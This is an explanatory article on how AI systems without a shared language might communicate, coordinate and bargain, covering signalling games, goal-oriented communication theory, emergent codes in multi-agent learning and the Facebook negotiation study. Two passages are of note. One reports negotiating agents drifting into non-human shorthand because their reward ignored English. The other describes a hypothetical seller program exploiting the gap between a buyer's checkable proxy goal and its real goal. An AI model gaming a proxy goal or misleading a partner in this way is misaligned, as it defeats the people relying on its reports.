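# Bargaining and communication among AI systems with no shared language, and the games used to test their cooperation

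## What does it mean for AI systems to share no language?

Two AI systems from different developers may not understand each other when they interact. One company's purchasing agent may have to settle a price with another company's sales agent, or two makes of self-driving car may have to merge into the same lane. Research on how such systems could communicate, cooperate and bargain draws on game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), the philosophy of language, and experiments in which programs play games together. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) gave much of this work its current name, cooperative AI. One of the paper's examples is a car that must communicate with "another brand of driver AI" well enough for the two to travel safely in close convoy.

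People sometimes manage to communicate without a common language. In 2000, two computer scientists in Barcelona for a conference on autonomous agents went shopping for souvenirs. The shopkeeper spoke only Catalan, and they spoke only English and Polish. They pointed at the things they wanted, and he pointed at coins in their hands. They haggled a little by offering fewer coins. They bought the souvenirs and learned the Catalan names for them.

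The two sides had no words in common, but they could see the same objects and point to them. They also understood buying, selling and money, and each could guess what the other wanted. The same purchase would probably have failed over a telephone. "No shared language" can therefore mean several different things, and it helps to separate them before asking how two machines could deal with them.

### Channel, code, concepts, expectations

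Two AI systems may lack a channel, meaning a medium that one can alter and the other can observe. In the shop, visible gestures were enough, but software usually needs a network connection and a format that both ends can read. A channel can also be too limited for the task. Dafoe and colleagues point to limited bandwidth, which forces the parties to compress what they send, and to delay, which causes the most trouble when the situation is changing fast.

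Even with a channel, the pair may still lack a code, which is a mapping between signals and meanings. People usually mean this when they say that two parties have no common language. The Barcelona customers had no code when they came in, but had begun to learn one by the time they left.

Codes in turn rely on concepts, the categories into which each side divides the world. Suppose a shopping program points to three postcards and sends a label. A seller's program will probably take the label to mean "postcard". If the shopping program then points to a necklace and sends the same label, "souvenir" is a better guess. The inference works because both programs sort goods into similar classes. A seller's program that sorted its stock by supplier or weight would infer a different meaning, and it might be some time before either program detected the mismatch.

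Senders and receivers can communicate with perfect success even though they divide the world differently. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) gives an example in which two senders describe what a professor is wearing. One reports dress or suit, the other reports red or blue, and a receiver has to identify the outfit from the two reports together. In the standard learning models, the receiver comes to respond correctly to all four combinations, but it learns them as four unrelated wholes. If it loses the colour report, it can no longer use "dress" either. Nobody could tell from the success rate that the receiver distinguishes four outfits while the senders distinguish garments and colours. The problem comes from the learning rule, and Freeborn also constructs receivers that do learn from the separate parts.

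Sharing a language is also different from sharing expectations about how the other side will act. In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis recalls that the telephone system in his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, used to cut off local calls after three minutes. The call could resume only if one party rang back while the other waited, and residents came to expect the original caller to ring back. A visitor who spoke perfect English and knew all about telephones could still have done the wrong thing because they didn't know this convention.

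Two language models that both write English are in much the same position as that visitor. They share a channel (text) and a code (English). Their concepts probably overlap a lot, since both learned from human writing, though a word like "finished" may not mean exactly the same thing to each. But sharing English does not settle who takes which half of a joint task, who retries after a dropped connection, or whether silence counts as consent. The models can discuss these things if they have time before they must act, but discussion also depends on shared habits about who proposes and what counts as acceptance. Where their interests conflict, a model may have no reason to believe the other's cheap talk, meaning messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

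### Signals that start with no meaning

According to an old argument, parties with no code could not create one by agreement, because the first agreement about words would have needed words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) quotes Bertrand Russell's joke about a "parliament of hitherto speechless elders" meeting to decide what to call a cow.

Lewis argued that conventions do not need agreements. On his first, rough definition, a convention is a regularity in behaviour that everyone in a group follows, expects the others to follow, and prefers to follow provided the others do. There must also be an alternative that would have worked if people had expected it instead. Driving on the right is a familiar example. Past success is enough to create the expectation, and the expectation keeps the behaviour going. For a pair of AI systems, a convention is one of several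 equally good ways to act or signal, and it works only if both use the same one.

Lewis treated communication as a problem of this kind, by way of what is now the standard signalling game. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, set it out in four steps:

1. A sender observes the state of the world, which the receiver cannot see.
2. The sender chooses a signal from a fixed set. No signal means anything at the start.
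3. The receiver observes the signal and chooses an act.
4. Both receive a payoff that depends on the state and the act.

Formally, the sender's strategy is a function from states to signals, and the receiver's is a function from signals to acts. Either strategy may include chance. A payoff function assigns a number to each pair of state and act, so a signal affects the payoff only through the act the receiver chooses in response.

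The smallest interesting version has two equally likely states, two signals and two acts, and both players get a payoff of 1 if the act fits the state and 0 otherwise. Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* illustrates it with the story of Paul Revere. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea. Revere, who must place the defences, sees only whether one or two lanterns hang in the belfry. Each man has four possible strategies, and the table gives the average payoff to each man for every combination.

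| Sexton's strategy | Revere reads one as land, two as sea | Revere reads one as sea, two as land | Revere always defends the land | Revere always defends the sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for land, two for sea | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One for sea, two for land | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always one | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Always two | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The two cells containing a 1 are the game's two perfect conventions. The poem uses "one if by land", but the reverse would have worked equally well. In the cells containing a 0, each man follows a sensible code, but the codes are opposite, so Revere defends the wrong place every time. The University of Edinburgh's *Simulating Language 2015, lecture 2 pre-reading* (2015) notes that a mismatch like this is worse than having no signals and picking an act at random.

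Both perfect conventions are Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Players can also be in equilibrium without communicating at all. Suppose the sexton always hangs one lantern and Revere always defends the land. The sexton can't improve the outcome by varying the signal, because Revere would ignore it. Revere can't do better by watching the lanterns either, since there is always just one.

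The number of conventions grows quickly with the number of states. With *n* states and *n* signals, the first state can take any of the *n* signals, the next any of the remaining *n* − 1, and so on, which gives *n*! perfect conventions. *A Tree Formulation for Signaling Games* (Dassiou and Glycopantis, 2013) gives the more general count of *m*!/(*m* − *n*)! for *n* states and *m* signals, where *m* is at least *n*. Spare signals therefore increase the number of conventions. For example, adding a third signal to a game with two states and two signals raises the count from two to six.

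If two systems each pick one of the *n*! conventions independently and at random, they pick the same one with probability 1/*n*!, which is 1/2 for two states, 1/6 for three, 1/24 for four and less than one in three million for ten. Two codes can also agree on only some states. With three states, they match completely one time in six, on exactly one state half the time, and on nothing one time in three. On average, the receiver acts correctly in a third of cases, which is no better than guessing. The same holds for every *n*, because two codes chosen this way agree on one state on average, giving a success rate of 1/*n*.

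Real systems seldom choose entirely at random. Some options are focal points, which stand out to all players and so let them converge without communicating. A pair that meets repeatedly can also learn. Hu and colleagues study a simple kind of learning in which neither player reasons about the other. It can be pictured with urns. The sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls that stand for signals, and the receiver has an urn for each signal, filled with balls that stand for acts. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, does what it indicates and puts it back. If the act fits the state, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier proof that, in the game with two equally likely states, the players eventually reach a perfect convention.

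Hu and colleagues prove that in larger games the same process can settle permanently on a flawed code. For example, with three states, the sender may end up using one signal for two of them and the other two signals for the third. The receiver then gets the third state right every time and the others half the time, for a success rate of two in three, and neither player can fix the code alone.

### Coordination, conflict and the games between them

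In the lantern game, both players want the same thing, and the only difficulty is that neither knows what the other will do. In most dealings between separate parties, interests align less fully. Lewis, following the economist Thomas Schelling, places games on a spectrum from perfectly coinciding interests to perfectly opposed ones. One example can be adjusted to cover the whole range. Two people, A and B, must each choose a restaurant for the evening without knowing the other's choice. In the tables, A's payoff comes first.

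A pure coordination game gives all players the same payoff and asks only that they make compatible choices. Here A and B want to meet and do not care where:

| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a zero-sum game the payoffs always add up to the same total, so that one player's gain is a loss to the others. Suppose A still wants to find B, but B would like to eat in peace:

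| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| A goes to Fabio's | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Wherever A and B go, one of them would have done better to go elsewhere. In the only equilibrium, each tosses a private coin to decide. B has no reason to tell A the truth about the evening's plans, and A has no reason to believe B.

A mixed-motive game lies between these. The players can gain together but disagree about which outcome is best. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version both want to meet, but A prefers Luigi's and B prefers Fabio's:

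| | B goes to Luigi's | B goes to Fabio's |
|---|---|---|
| A goes to Luigi's | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A goes to Fabio's | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Meeting at either restaurant is an equilibrium, and each favours one player. In a third equilibrium, which favours neither, each player goes to their own preferred restaurant with probability 2/3. They then miss each other five times in nine, and each averages a payoff of 2/3, less than the 1 that the less favoured player gets from a meeting. If both can see the same coin toss and let it decide, they always meet and each averages 3/2. But a shared vocabulary is not enough for this, because they also have to agree to use the coin and to follow it when the result favours the other player.

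Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of two-player games with two options each. There are 144 such games if only each player's ranking of the outcomes counts, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. But AI research long put more emphasis on pure conflict. Dafoe and colleagues examined citations up to 2020 and found that roughly 10 to 15% of the multi-agent work cited by machine-learning papers concerned pure conflict, compared with 2% of that cited by economics papers. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a course on the subject, argues for concentrating on mixed motives because they describe most real interactions, and because companies already have commercial reasons to make their systems work well when everyone wants the same thing.

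### Self-play and cross-play

The type of game also determines how much an agent can learn from self-play, which means training or testing it with copies of itself. Self-play suits two-player zero-sum games very well because, as Dafoe and colleagues briefly mention, the equilibrium strategies of these games are interchangeable and carry a worst-case guarantee. A player that follows its half of any equilibrium is guaranteed at least a certain average result whatever the opponent does, and it does not need to know which equilibrium the opponent is following.

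An agent that has learned a perfect convention with one partner may still fail with another. Two pairs, each with a sexton and a Revere, could train separately until both score 1. The first sexton and the second Revere would then score 1 together if the two pairs happened to learn the same convention, and 0 otherwise. Cross-play means testing agents together when they trained separately or when different people wrote them. Researchers often present the results in a grid with a row and a column for each agent, with self-play scores on the diagonal and cross-play scores elsewhere. If each agent has mastered a private convention, we would expect ones on the diagonal and much lower scores elsewhere.

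*Learning Compositional Negation in Populations of Roth-Erev and Neural Agents* (2020) points out that adding even one agent makes the signalling game substantially harder. An agent that adapts as closely as it can to its current partner may do worse with the others if they are converging on a different code.

Dafoe and colleagues report a similar problem on real roads, where self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles struggled with the assertiveness of human drivers, even in details as small as a car inching forward at an intersection.

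## Can two systems come to understand each other from nothing?

Two agents that practise together can give meanings to signals that had none. A system that meets a stranger may have a harder problem, because the stranger may already have a code it cannot change. For example, a computer connected to an unfamiliar printer does not know which document format the printer accepts. Usually somebody who knows both machines writes a driver. Juba and Sudan (2007), in *Towards Universal Semantic Communication*, asked whether the computer could learn to use the printer without that person's help. They wanted an answer that would hold for any pair of systems, so they described the problem as a human, Bob, receiving a radio signal from an extraterrestrial, Alice.

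The standard mathematical theory of communication does not help Bob much, because it assumes that both ends have already agreed on a protocol. Claude Shannon, who founded it in 1948, wanted to send data across a noisy channel without errors, and he set aside the meaning of the messages.

### Why the theory starts from goals

It is hard to define what it means for Bob to understand Alice. Juba and Sudan imagine that a third party gives Alice and Bob a dictionary that is correct except that it swaps a few symmetrical pairs of words. Bob takes Alice's "left" to mean "right" and her "clockwise" to mean "counter-clockwise". The conversation would make sense to both of them, and neither would discover the mistake unless they could check the words against something outside the conversation.

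In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) produced mistakes of this kind in simulation. Two agents took turns as sender and receiver in a signalling game with two states and two acts. The sender could not see the receiver's act, the receiver could not see the state, and neither knew which act suited which state. After 10,000 rounds the pairs scored perfectly, but in about 40% of the runs the two agents used the signals in opposite ways. One agent sent A for red and B for green, the other sent B for red and A for green, and each had learned the right response to the other's signals.

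The problem appeared when a third agent joined, because one of its partners used A for red and the other used A for green. Groups with this history did not recover over another 10,000 rounds. Groups of three whose members had all practised with one another from the start almost never developed the problem, and they could take in a fourth member.

Juba and Sudan accept that Bob must count an interaction as a success if he cannot tell it apart from a successful one. They then ask what he wants from the conversation. Sudan's *Communication Amid Uncertainty* gives the example of a tourist who asks for directions in a city where nobody speaks the tourist's language. The tourist will not learn the local words for things that never come up, but this is not a failure because the tourist only wanted to reach a destination. This approach, called goal-oriented communication, treats communication as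 a means to an end and judges it by whether the parties achieve that end.

### Users, servers and sensing

Goldreich, Juba and Sudan (2011) built a general model on this idea in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication*. A *user* has a goal and may need help from a *server* to achieve it. Both act in an environment, which may also give them feedback. Formally, each is a function, possibly randomized, that takes its current internal state and the messages it has just received, and returns a new state and the messages it will send next.

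An imaginary *referee* watches the environment and decides whether the user has succeeded. A goal consists of a referee and a description of how the environment can behave. Most of the results concern tasks that the user repeats without end, such as printing one document after another. Roughly, the user achieves such a goal if it fails only a finite number of times, so it can make mistakes while it is still working out the server's language.

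Three more definitions do most of the work:

- A server is *helpful* if there is at least one user strategy that achieves the goal with it, whatever has happened beforehand.
- *Sensing* is the user's ability to tell from feedback whether its goal is being achieved. It works like an alarm. Sensing is *safe* if the alarm keeps going off whenever the user is failing at its goal, and *viable* if, with a suitable server, the alarm eventually stops for good. It has to be both, since an alarm that never stops is safe and one that never rings is viable.
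- A user is *universal* for a class of servers if it achieves the goal with every server in the class, without knowing in advance which one it has.

The main theorem gives conditions under which a universal user exists. The user must be able to list the strategies it might need, and for every server in the class the list must contain a strategy that works and comes with safe and viable sensing. Goldreich and colleagues prove the theorem by constructing the user:

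1. It lists the possible strategies. Each one amounts to an interpretation of what the server's messages mean and what the server expects in return.
2. It acts on the first interpretation as if it were correct.
3. For a while it ignores the alarm, which may only reflect trouble left over from earlier.
4. After that, it drops the interpretation as soon as the alarm goes off, and moves to the next one on the list.

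The user cannot get stuck on an interpretation that fails, because safe sensing will eventually report the failure. Once the user reaches an interpretation that suits the server, viable sensing reports no failure, so the user keeps it. That interpretation has a finite position on the list, so the user reaches it after a finite number of failures. If sensing sometimes reports a failure by mistake, the user can go through the list in the order 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that it always returns to a good interpretation.

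Goldreich and colleagues illustrate the need for feedback with two printers. One prints the bits it receives, and the other prints them with 0s and 1s swapped. Each printer is helpful, but without feedback no single strategy works with both. A user that can see whether the last page came out correctly can start by sending the bits unchanged and, if the page is wrong, flip every bit from then on.

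A helpful server must tolerate mistakes, because the user has to learn by trial and error. A bank's server that permanently locks an account after three wrong passwords isn't helpful in this sense, even though it serves customers who know their passwords, because no strategy works once the account is locked.

### Answers that the user cannot check directly

A user that wants a printed page can sense success by looking at the page. It is less obvious what sensing could be when the user wants the answer to a question that is too hard for it. Juba and Sudan studied this case in 2007. Their user, Bob, can toss coins but can do only computations that finish in a reasonable (polynomial) time. He wants to decide a problem in PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question. The computation may take exponentially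 long, so Bob probably can't do it himself, but Alice can.

Bob checks Alice's answers with an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier cross-examines a powerful prover using partly random questions. A prover making a false claim has only a small chance of convincing the verifier, however it answers. Every problem in PSPACE has such a proof. Bob picks an interpretation of Alice's language, a time limit and a candidate answer, yes or no. He then cross-examines Alice repeatedly, using that interpretation to read her replies, and accepts the answer if she passes most of the time. A wrong interpretation will usually turn her replies into nonsense, and it is very unlikely to make him accept a false answer. Bob can therefore decide any PSPACE problem with any Alice who is powerful enough and helpful.

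Bob cannot go beyond PSPACE, even if Alice can solve every problem. Juba and Sudan model an unknown language by letting Alice be any member of a wide class. For each possible Alice, the class also includes every version of her that speaks through a code that is quick to apply and reverse. They prove that for any problem outside PSPACE and any Bob, the class contains an Alice who could help someone else solve it but not this Bob.

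If Bob both understood and trusted an all-powerful Alice, he could ask her any question and accept her answer. Earlier work on interactive proofs had shown that a Bob who understands Alice but does not trust her can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE. Juba and Sudan found that the same limit applies when Bob does not understand her. In both cases he has to check her answers, and he can verify answers only for problems in PSPACE.

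### The cost of trying everything

These theorems guarantee that Bob will succeed, but he may take a very long time. If *k* unknown bits specify a printer's format, there are 2^*k* possible formats. With 20 bits, Bob may need up to 1,048,576 trials, or about half that on average if all formats are equally likely. At one trial a second, the full search takes about 12 days with 20 bits and nearly 35,000 years with 40.

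One might hope that a more intelligent user could find a shortcut. Goldreich and colleagues show that in general it can't, by considering servers with passwords. Take any helpful server and change it so that it ignores every message that does not begin with a particular string of bits. It is still helpful, since a user that knows the string can put it in front of each message. A user that doesn't know the string gets silence after every wrong guess, and all it learns is that this guess was wrong. After *m* guesses at a password of *ℓ* bits, the chance that it has found the password is at most *m*/2^*ℓ*. It follows that for every user strategy there is some password that leads to at least 2^(*ℓ* − 2) errors on average, or 262,144 for 20 bits. (This is for the simple case in which every round without the password counts as an error. The general bound is lower but still exponential.)

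The argument assumes that a wrong guess reveals nothing about how to correct it, as with a password check, but most real systems reveal more. If each of the printer's 20 bits controlled a different visible feature, such as the page orientation or the order of the colours, the user could tell from one bad page which bits to change. Goldreich and colleagues conjecture that there are natural classes of servers for which the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of the correct interpretation's position on the list, which would mean about 20 errors instead of a million. They present their own construction as a proof of what is possible and advise against building it.

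Prior knowledge also helps, because the user can try the most likely interpretations first. If nine in ten printers use one of eight common formats, a user that starts with those eight will succeed within eight trials 90% of the time, and will need the universal strategy only for the remaining printers. If the user's beliefs about printers are wrong, it takes longer but still succeeds. Sudan says that he and Juba found in a later paper that communication becomes more efficient as the parties' beliefs become more compatible.

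Juba, Kalai and colleagues, in *Compression without a common prior*, worked out the effect of overlapping beliefs exactly for a related problem. A sender wants to convey a message in as few bits as possible. If both sides assigned exactly the same probability to every message, the sender could transmit the number *n* to mean "the *n*th most likely message". But this breaks down if their rankings differ even slightly. Suppose instead that for every message the receiver's probability is within a factor *α* of the sender's. The two also share a kind of dictionary, in which each code word is ambiguous and longer code words have fewer possible meanings. The scheme then has two rules:

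1. The sender uses the shortest code word for which the intended message is more than *α*² times as probable, by the sender's estimate, as any other message the word could stand for.
2. The receiver picks whichever of the word's possible meanings it considers most probable.

The receiver always gets the right message. The difference in beliefs can lower the probability of the intended message by at most a factor of *α* and raise a rival's by at most the same factor, so if the sender considers the intended message more than *α*² times as likely as a rival, the receiver will still consider it more likely. The sender transmits at most *H* + 2 log₂ *α* + 2 bits on average, where *H* is the entropy of the sender's distribution, which measures uncertainty about the message. For 1,024 equally likely messages, *H* is 10 bits, so the bound is 14 bits if the two sides' estimates can differ by a factor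 of 2, and 20 bits if they can differ by a factor of 16. Each doubling of the disagreement adds two bits to the bound, whereas each extra unknown bit in a password doubles the search.

This scheme needs the dictionary, so it does not let two systems start from nothing. But it suggests how systems that already share most of a language could handle the part they don't share. Juba and colleagues propose that a computer and a printer could first try a small *α*, check whether the document arrived intact, which is again a form of sensing, and retry with a larger *α* if it did not.

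### Doing without feedback

Whether a user needs sensing depends on whether it ever has to stop. Goldreich and colleagues call a goal one-shot if the user pursues it only once and must halt when the job is done, as when printing a single document. A universal user halts, with high probability, only after it has succeeded. Its halting rule therefore serves as a test of whether the goal has been achieved, which is what sensing means, so no user can be universal for a one-shot goal without sensing.

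A user that repeats its task forever can sometimes succeed without knowing which attempts worked. Suppose it must get one correct copy of each document, and wasted paper doesn't matter. It prints the first document in the first format on its list, the second document in the first two formats, the third in the first three, and so on. If the correct format is number 500, every document from the 500th onwards will have a correct copy, though the user never finds out which copy it is. This works only because the goal allows wrong copies and early failures, and because failed attempts don't affect later printing. If a wrong page did any harm, the user would need to know which pages were wrong.

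### Learning by watching

Trial and error requires a partner that responds, but other proposals try to do without one. In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for radio messages to other civilisations. He claimed that such messages could explain mathematics, physics and even simple stories to any recipient that was sufficiently humanlike. Juba and Sudan think the problem lies in the "humanlike" condition, because a reader of Lincos has to generalise from lists of examples in the way the sender intended, and the sender never finds out whether it has. They add that the scheme assumes such lists can specify every concept of interest.

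In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication* (2022), Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues consider the reverse situation, in which the recipient has a large collection of messages and no dictionary. Their motivating example is sperm whale communication. Their method searches many possible translators for the one whose output is most plausible overall. It needs no parallel texts, but it needs a *prior*, an estimate of how plausible a sentence would be as a translation, which a language model could supply.

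They give a small example with English and Welsh sentences about which animals eat which. In the English text only sharks eat their own kind. In the Welsh text only one sentence repeats a noun, *siarc*, which therefore probably means "shark". The noun that appears with *siarc* in another sentence should then be "salmon", and so on through the food chain. With richer knowledge there are more such clues. For a simple mathematical version of this setting, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with 99% probability the translator's error rate is at most a constant times

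log *n* / (*a*²*d*) + (1/*a*) √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

Here *n* is the number of things the target language can refer to, *r* is the number the source language refers to, and *m* is the number of sentences observed. The average number of facts about each thing is *d*, and *a* measures how far the facts in the two languages agree, from just above 0 to 1. More sentences shrink the second term but not the first. Reducing the first term requires more common ground between the languages or more complex subject matter.

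In a second model, the languages share no structure, but some sentences, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow", are nonsense to everybody. A translator that produces nonsense must be wrong, so enough sentences will rule out all translators except those close to the correct one. Experiments on small artificial languages agreed with both sets of results.

The theorems establish how much text is enough, but not how to find the best translator in a reasonable time. Even for an experiment with nine things in one language and ten in the other, there are 3,628,800 ways to match them. Symmetry causes a further problem. If an eavesdropper on Paul Revere's signals sees one lantern half the time and two lanterns the other half, and the British are equally likely to come by land or by sea, the eavesdropper can never work out which signal means which just by watching the belfry. An observer who could also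 place defences and see the result would need only one attempt. Observation seems most useful for narrowing the possible interpretations, which interaction can then test.

### Partners with goals of their own

So far the server has existed only to help, but few partners do. Goldreich and colleagues also describe a symmetric model in which every party has its own goal and the referee judges each goal separately. Their main theorem applies to each party separately. If the other party is helpful for my goal, meaning some strategy of mine would achieve it, then under similar conditions on sensing I have a universal strategy that achieves it too. If both parties use universal strategies, and each strategy is also helpful to the other party, both achieve their goals.

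The second of those conditions can easily fail, even when the parties want the same thing. Suppose a sender and a receiver in the two-lantern game start with opposite codes, and each switches to the other code after every failure. Either would succeed after one failure if its partner kept the same code. But because both switch at the same time, their codes never match. If each tossed a coin to decide whether to switch, they would soon match. Goldreich and colleagues leave open which classes of strategies allow both parties to be universal and helpful at once. The model also assumes that each party's goal is settled in advance. *From Information Freshness to Semantics of Information and Goal-oriented Communications* (2025), a review of the engineering research, still lists unknown and changing goals as a direction for future work.

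A partner that gains from being misunderstood is a more serious problem. *Universal Semantic Communication II* (Juba and Sudan, 2008) distinguishes a system's actual goal, which may depend on facts it can't observe, from a substitute goal it can check for itself. A dishonest partner can exploit any gap between the two. For example, a program assigned to buy 100 chairs might treat a confirmation from the seller's program as success. If the seller's "unit" is a chair without its legs, the confirmation still arrives and the program wrongly records a success. Having somebody inspect the delivery would reveal the problem. A program that buys chairs every week could then change its interpretation or its supplier, but if this was its only purchase, the money is already spent.

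Better sensing protects the user from false success, even with a hostile partner. In the PSPACE case, an Alice who wants to mislead Bob can refuse to help him, but she has little chance of convincing him of a false answer. Goldreich and colleagues prove something similar in general. If a sensing function promptly detects failure with every server in a sufficiently wide class of helpful ones, it also does so with every other server, with at most twice the chance of error. This is because a helpful server may help only users who begin each message with some long prefix, and behave arbitrarily badly towards everyone else. Sensing that is safe with all such servers must therefore also be safe with hostile ones.

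However, sensing cannot make a partner cooperate. In a zero-sum game, a partner that plays well is not helpful under any interpretation, so the universal user will notice each failure and try the next item on its list. If the list is infinite, the user can never conclude that the partner is hostile, because a helpful partner whose language comes later on the list would have looked the same so far.

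## How do differently built systems exchange messages in practice?

Trying every possible interpretation could take thousands of years, so engineers connecting real systems usually give them something in common beforehand. Engineers may give the agents a procedure for bargaining over a vocabulary, train them together until they develop a private code, or have them use English and a published standard for formatting messages. A more recent approach is to send numbers from inside one model to another instead of words.

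### Bargaining over a vocabulary

Early developers of software agents tried to design a single language that all agents could use. Two such languages, KQML and FIPA-ACL, labelled each message with the act it performed, such as a query or a commitment, and took their vocabulary from hand-built lists of concepts. *Beyond Message Passing*, a survey of agent protocols by Yuan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), describes these languages as expressive but often too rigid for open-ended settings.

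Gmytrasiewicz, in *Negotiation as a Mechanism for Language Evolution*, proposed in 2002 that agents should build a language themselves when they meet. The design assumes that each agent stores facts as sentences in some internal notation, and that the two notations may differ. It works like this:

1. The speaker translates a sentence from its own notation into the shared language, and the hearer translates it into the hearer's notation.
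2. Sooner or later the speaker has something worth sending that the shared language cannot express, perhaps because there is no shared language yet.
3. The failed translation tells the agents that a new word or grammar rule would benefit them both.
4. They negotiate over what to add.

Agents have something to negotiate about because each prefers a language that is easy for it to use. Suppose one warehouse robot stores positions as grid squares and another stores them as distances and angles. Each robot gains 10 from being able to report positions, minus 3 if it has to convert to the other's system. If they adopt grid squares, the first robot gets 10 and the second gets 7. If they adopt distances and angles, the payoffs are reversed. If they don't agree, both get 0. This is a mixed-motive game with the same structure as the choice between Luigi's and Fabio's.

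The agents also need a way to make and accept offers before they have much of a language, the same problem Russell's speechless elders faced. Gmytrasiewicz further assumes that the agents are rational and that the new language is unambiguous. The two-page paper reports no experiments, and neural networks do not normally store their knowledge as a list of sentences that a translator could convert. There is therefore little evidence that the original scheme would work across architectures, although language models have since made a version of it practical.

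### Codes that agents learn together

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earned a reward. OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* (2017) describes agents that developed a language this way in a simple two-dimensional world with coloured landmarks. Each agent could move and broadcast symbols, and its reward was the sum of all the agents' individual rewards.

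The symbols acquire meaning through reward, much as they did in the signalling game, but here the reward changes a neural network's weights instead of the balls in an urn. If a speaker happens to send symbol 7 for the blue landmark and the listener happens to go there, the reward makes both more likely to do the same again.

OpenAI's agents learned from success and failure, and also from a calculation of how a small change in each message would have affected the future reward. During training, the software used this calculation to correct the sender. This speeds up learning, but the correction has to pass from the listener's network into the sender's, so two companies could use this method only by training their agents jointly.

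The codes also depended heavily on the details of training, so two laboratories that trained their agents differently would have little reason to expect the same code. The agents often relied on a single symbol separated by pauses, rather like Morse code, until the researchers penalized every utterance slightly. When the agents had a large vocabulary, they used one word for a whole sentence, such as "red agent, go to blue landmark". With three agents, two actions and five landmarks, this takes 30 words, whereas a language that combines words needs only ten. The researchers encouraged the agents to combine words by rewarding the use of words that were already popular. Some agents also named landmarks by position, as "top-most" or "left-most", until the researchers removed the common coordinate system.

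### What happened in the Facebook negotiation study

A better-known case began with agents that already used English. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Mike Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) trained agents at Facebook to divide books, hats and balls between themselves. Each agent had private values for the items, adding up to 10 points, and both scored zero if they failed to agree.

Researchers trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. It wrote fluent English but compromised too readily. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve its deals, and found that if both agents in a conversation kept learning, their messages diverged from human language.

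The agents drifted from English because their reward depended only on how they divided the items. If one agent began repeating a phrase and the other learned to respond with a suitable division, the phrase worked as well as a grammatical sentence. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quotes Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers: "There was no reward to sticking to English language".

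Lewis and colleagues dealt with the drift in two ways. They let only one agent learn while its partner stayed a fixed model that imitated people, and after every four reinforcement updates they trained the learning agent again to imitate human dialogue. Facebook explained these precautions in its announcement of the research.

That summer, several news outlets reported that Facebook had shut down its chatbots in alarm. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) corrected the story and printed some of the messages, with strings such as "balls have zero to me to me to me". It attributed the gibberish to a software bug, but Lewis and colleagues mention no bug and describe it as a result of training both agents. In a post quoted by Netimperative, Batra objected that changing the parameters of an experiment is not the same as "shutting down AI".

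The study's results are more relevant to differently built systems than the gibberish is. Against the fixed imitation-trained model it had practised with, the reward-trained agent averaged 7.1 points to its partner's 4.2, and they reached a deal in 90% of conversations. Against people, it averaged 4.3 points to their 5.0, with deals in 67%. The agent and the people all used English, but a shared language did not make up for the agent having learned one partner's habits. A version that also simulated possible continuations before each message scored better against people, averaging 4.6 points to their 4.2, but reached a deal in only 57% of conversations.

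The agents in this experiment began with a language that people had taught them. A 2018 study of negotiating agents, discussed in a later section, examined whether agents with conflicting interests will develop an informative code from scratch.

### Mixing agents with different learned codes

Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how agents with separately learned codes work together. Four agents hunted two prey on an 18 by 18 grid. Each agent could see only the 5 by 5 area around it and broadcast a message to the whole team at every step.

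The researchers trained several teams separately and then mixed their members. In their notation, AAAA is a team that trained together, AAAB has one newcomer, and ABCD has four agents from four different training runs. A team of four contains six pairs of agents, and the number of pairs with a common history falls quickly:

| Team | Pairs that trained together |
|---|---|
| AAAA | 6 |
| AAAB | 3 |
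| AABB | 2 |
| AABC | 1 |
| ABCD | 0 |

Each team composition played 25,000 episodes. When teams used learned codes, their success rate fell clearly as they became more mixed. The rate fell only slightly for teams that did not communicate, which suggests that mismatched codes caused most of the drop. But agents that communicate may also learn hunting habits that depend on their messages, and Toquebiau and colleagues say the two causes are difficult to separate.

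Some of the agents learned a small language that people had defined, with words such as "Prey" and "North". During training, a hand-written program gave them correct descriptions of what they saw. These agents had the highest success rate in every kind of team, and their rate fell only moderately in mixed teams. Their messages averaged 1.19 words, whereas messages in the learned codes used two or four decimal numbers. People could also send them messages. When the researchers inserted one about prey to the north, the agents became more likely to go north.

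Another group learned to send numerical messages close to a numerical encoding of the same descriptions, but it lost about as much from mixing as the agents with unguided codes. Closeness to a common language was apparently not enough to prevent the loss if each team could still develop its own variations.

All these agents came from separate runs of the same algorithm with the same network design. Agents from different developers would usually differ in more ways, so the experiment probably understates the difficulty of combining them.

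### Natural language and negotiated formats

Language models from different companies already share English, even when their internal designs differ. But English can be ambiguous, and a large model has to run each time a message arrives. A fixed format, such as a standard for banking data, takes little computation to process but covers only its own subject.

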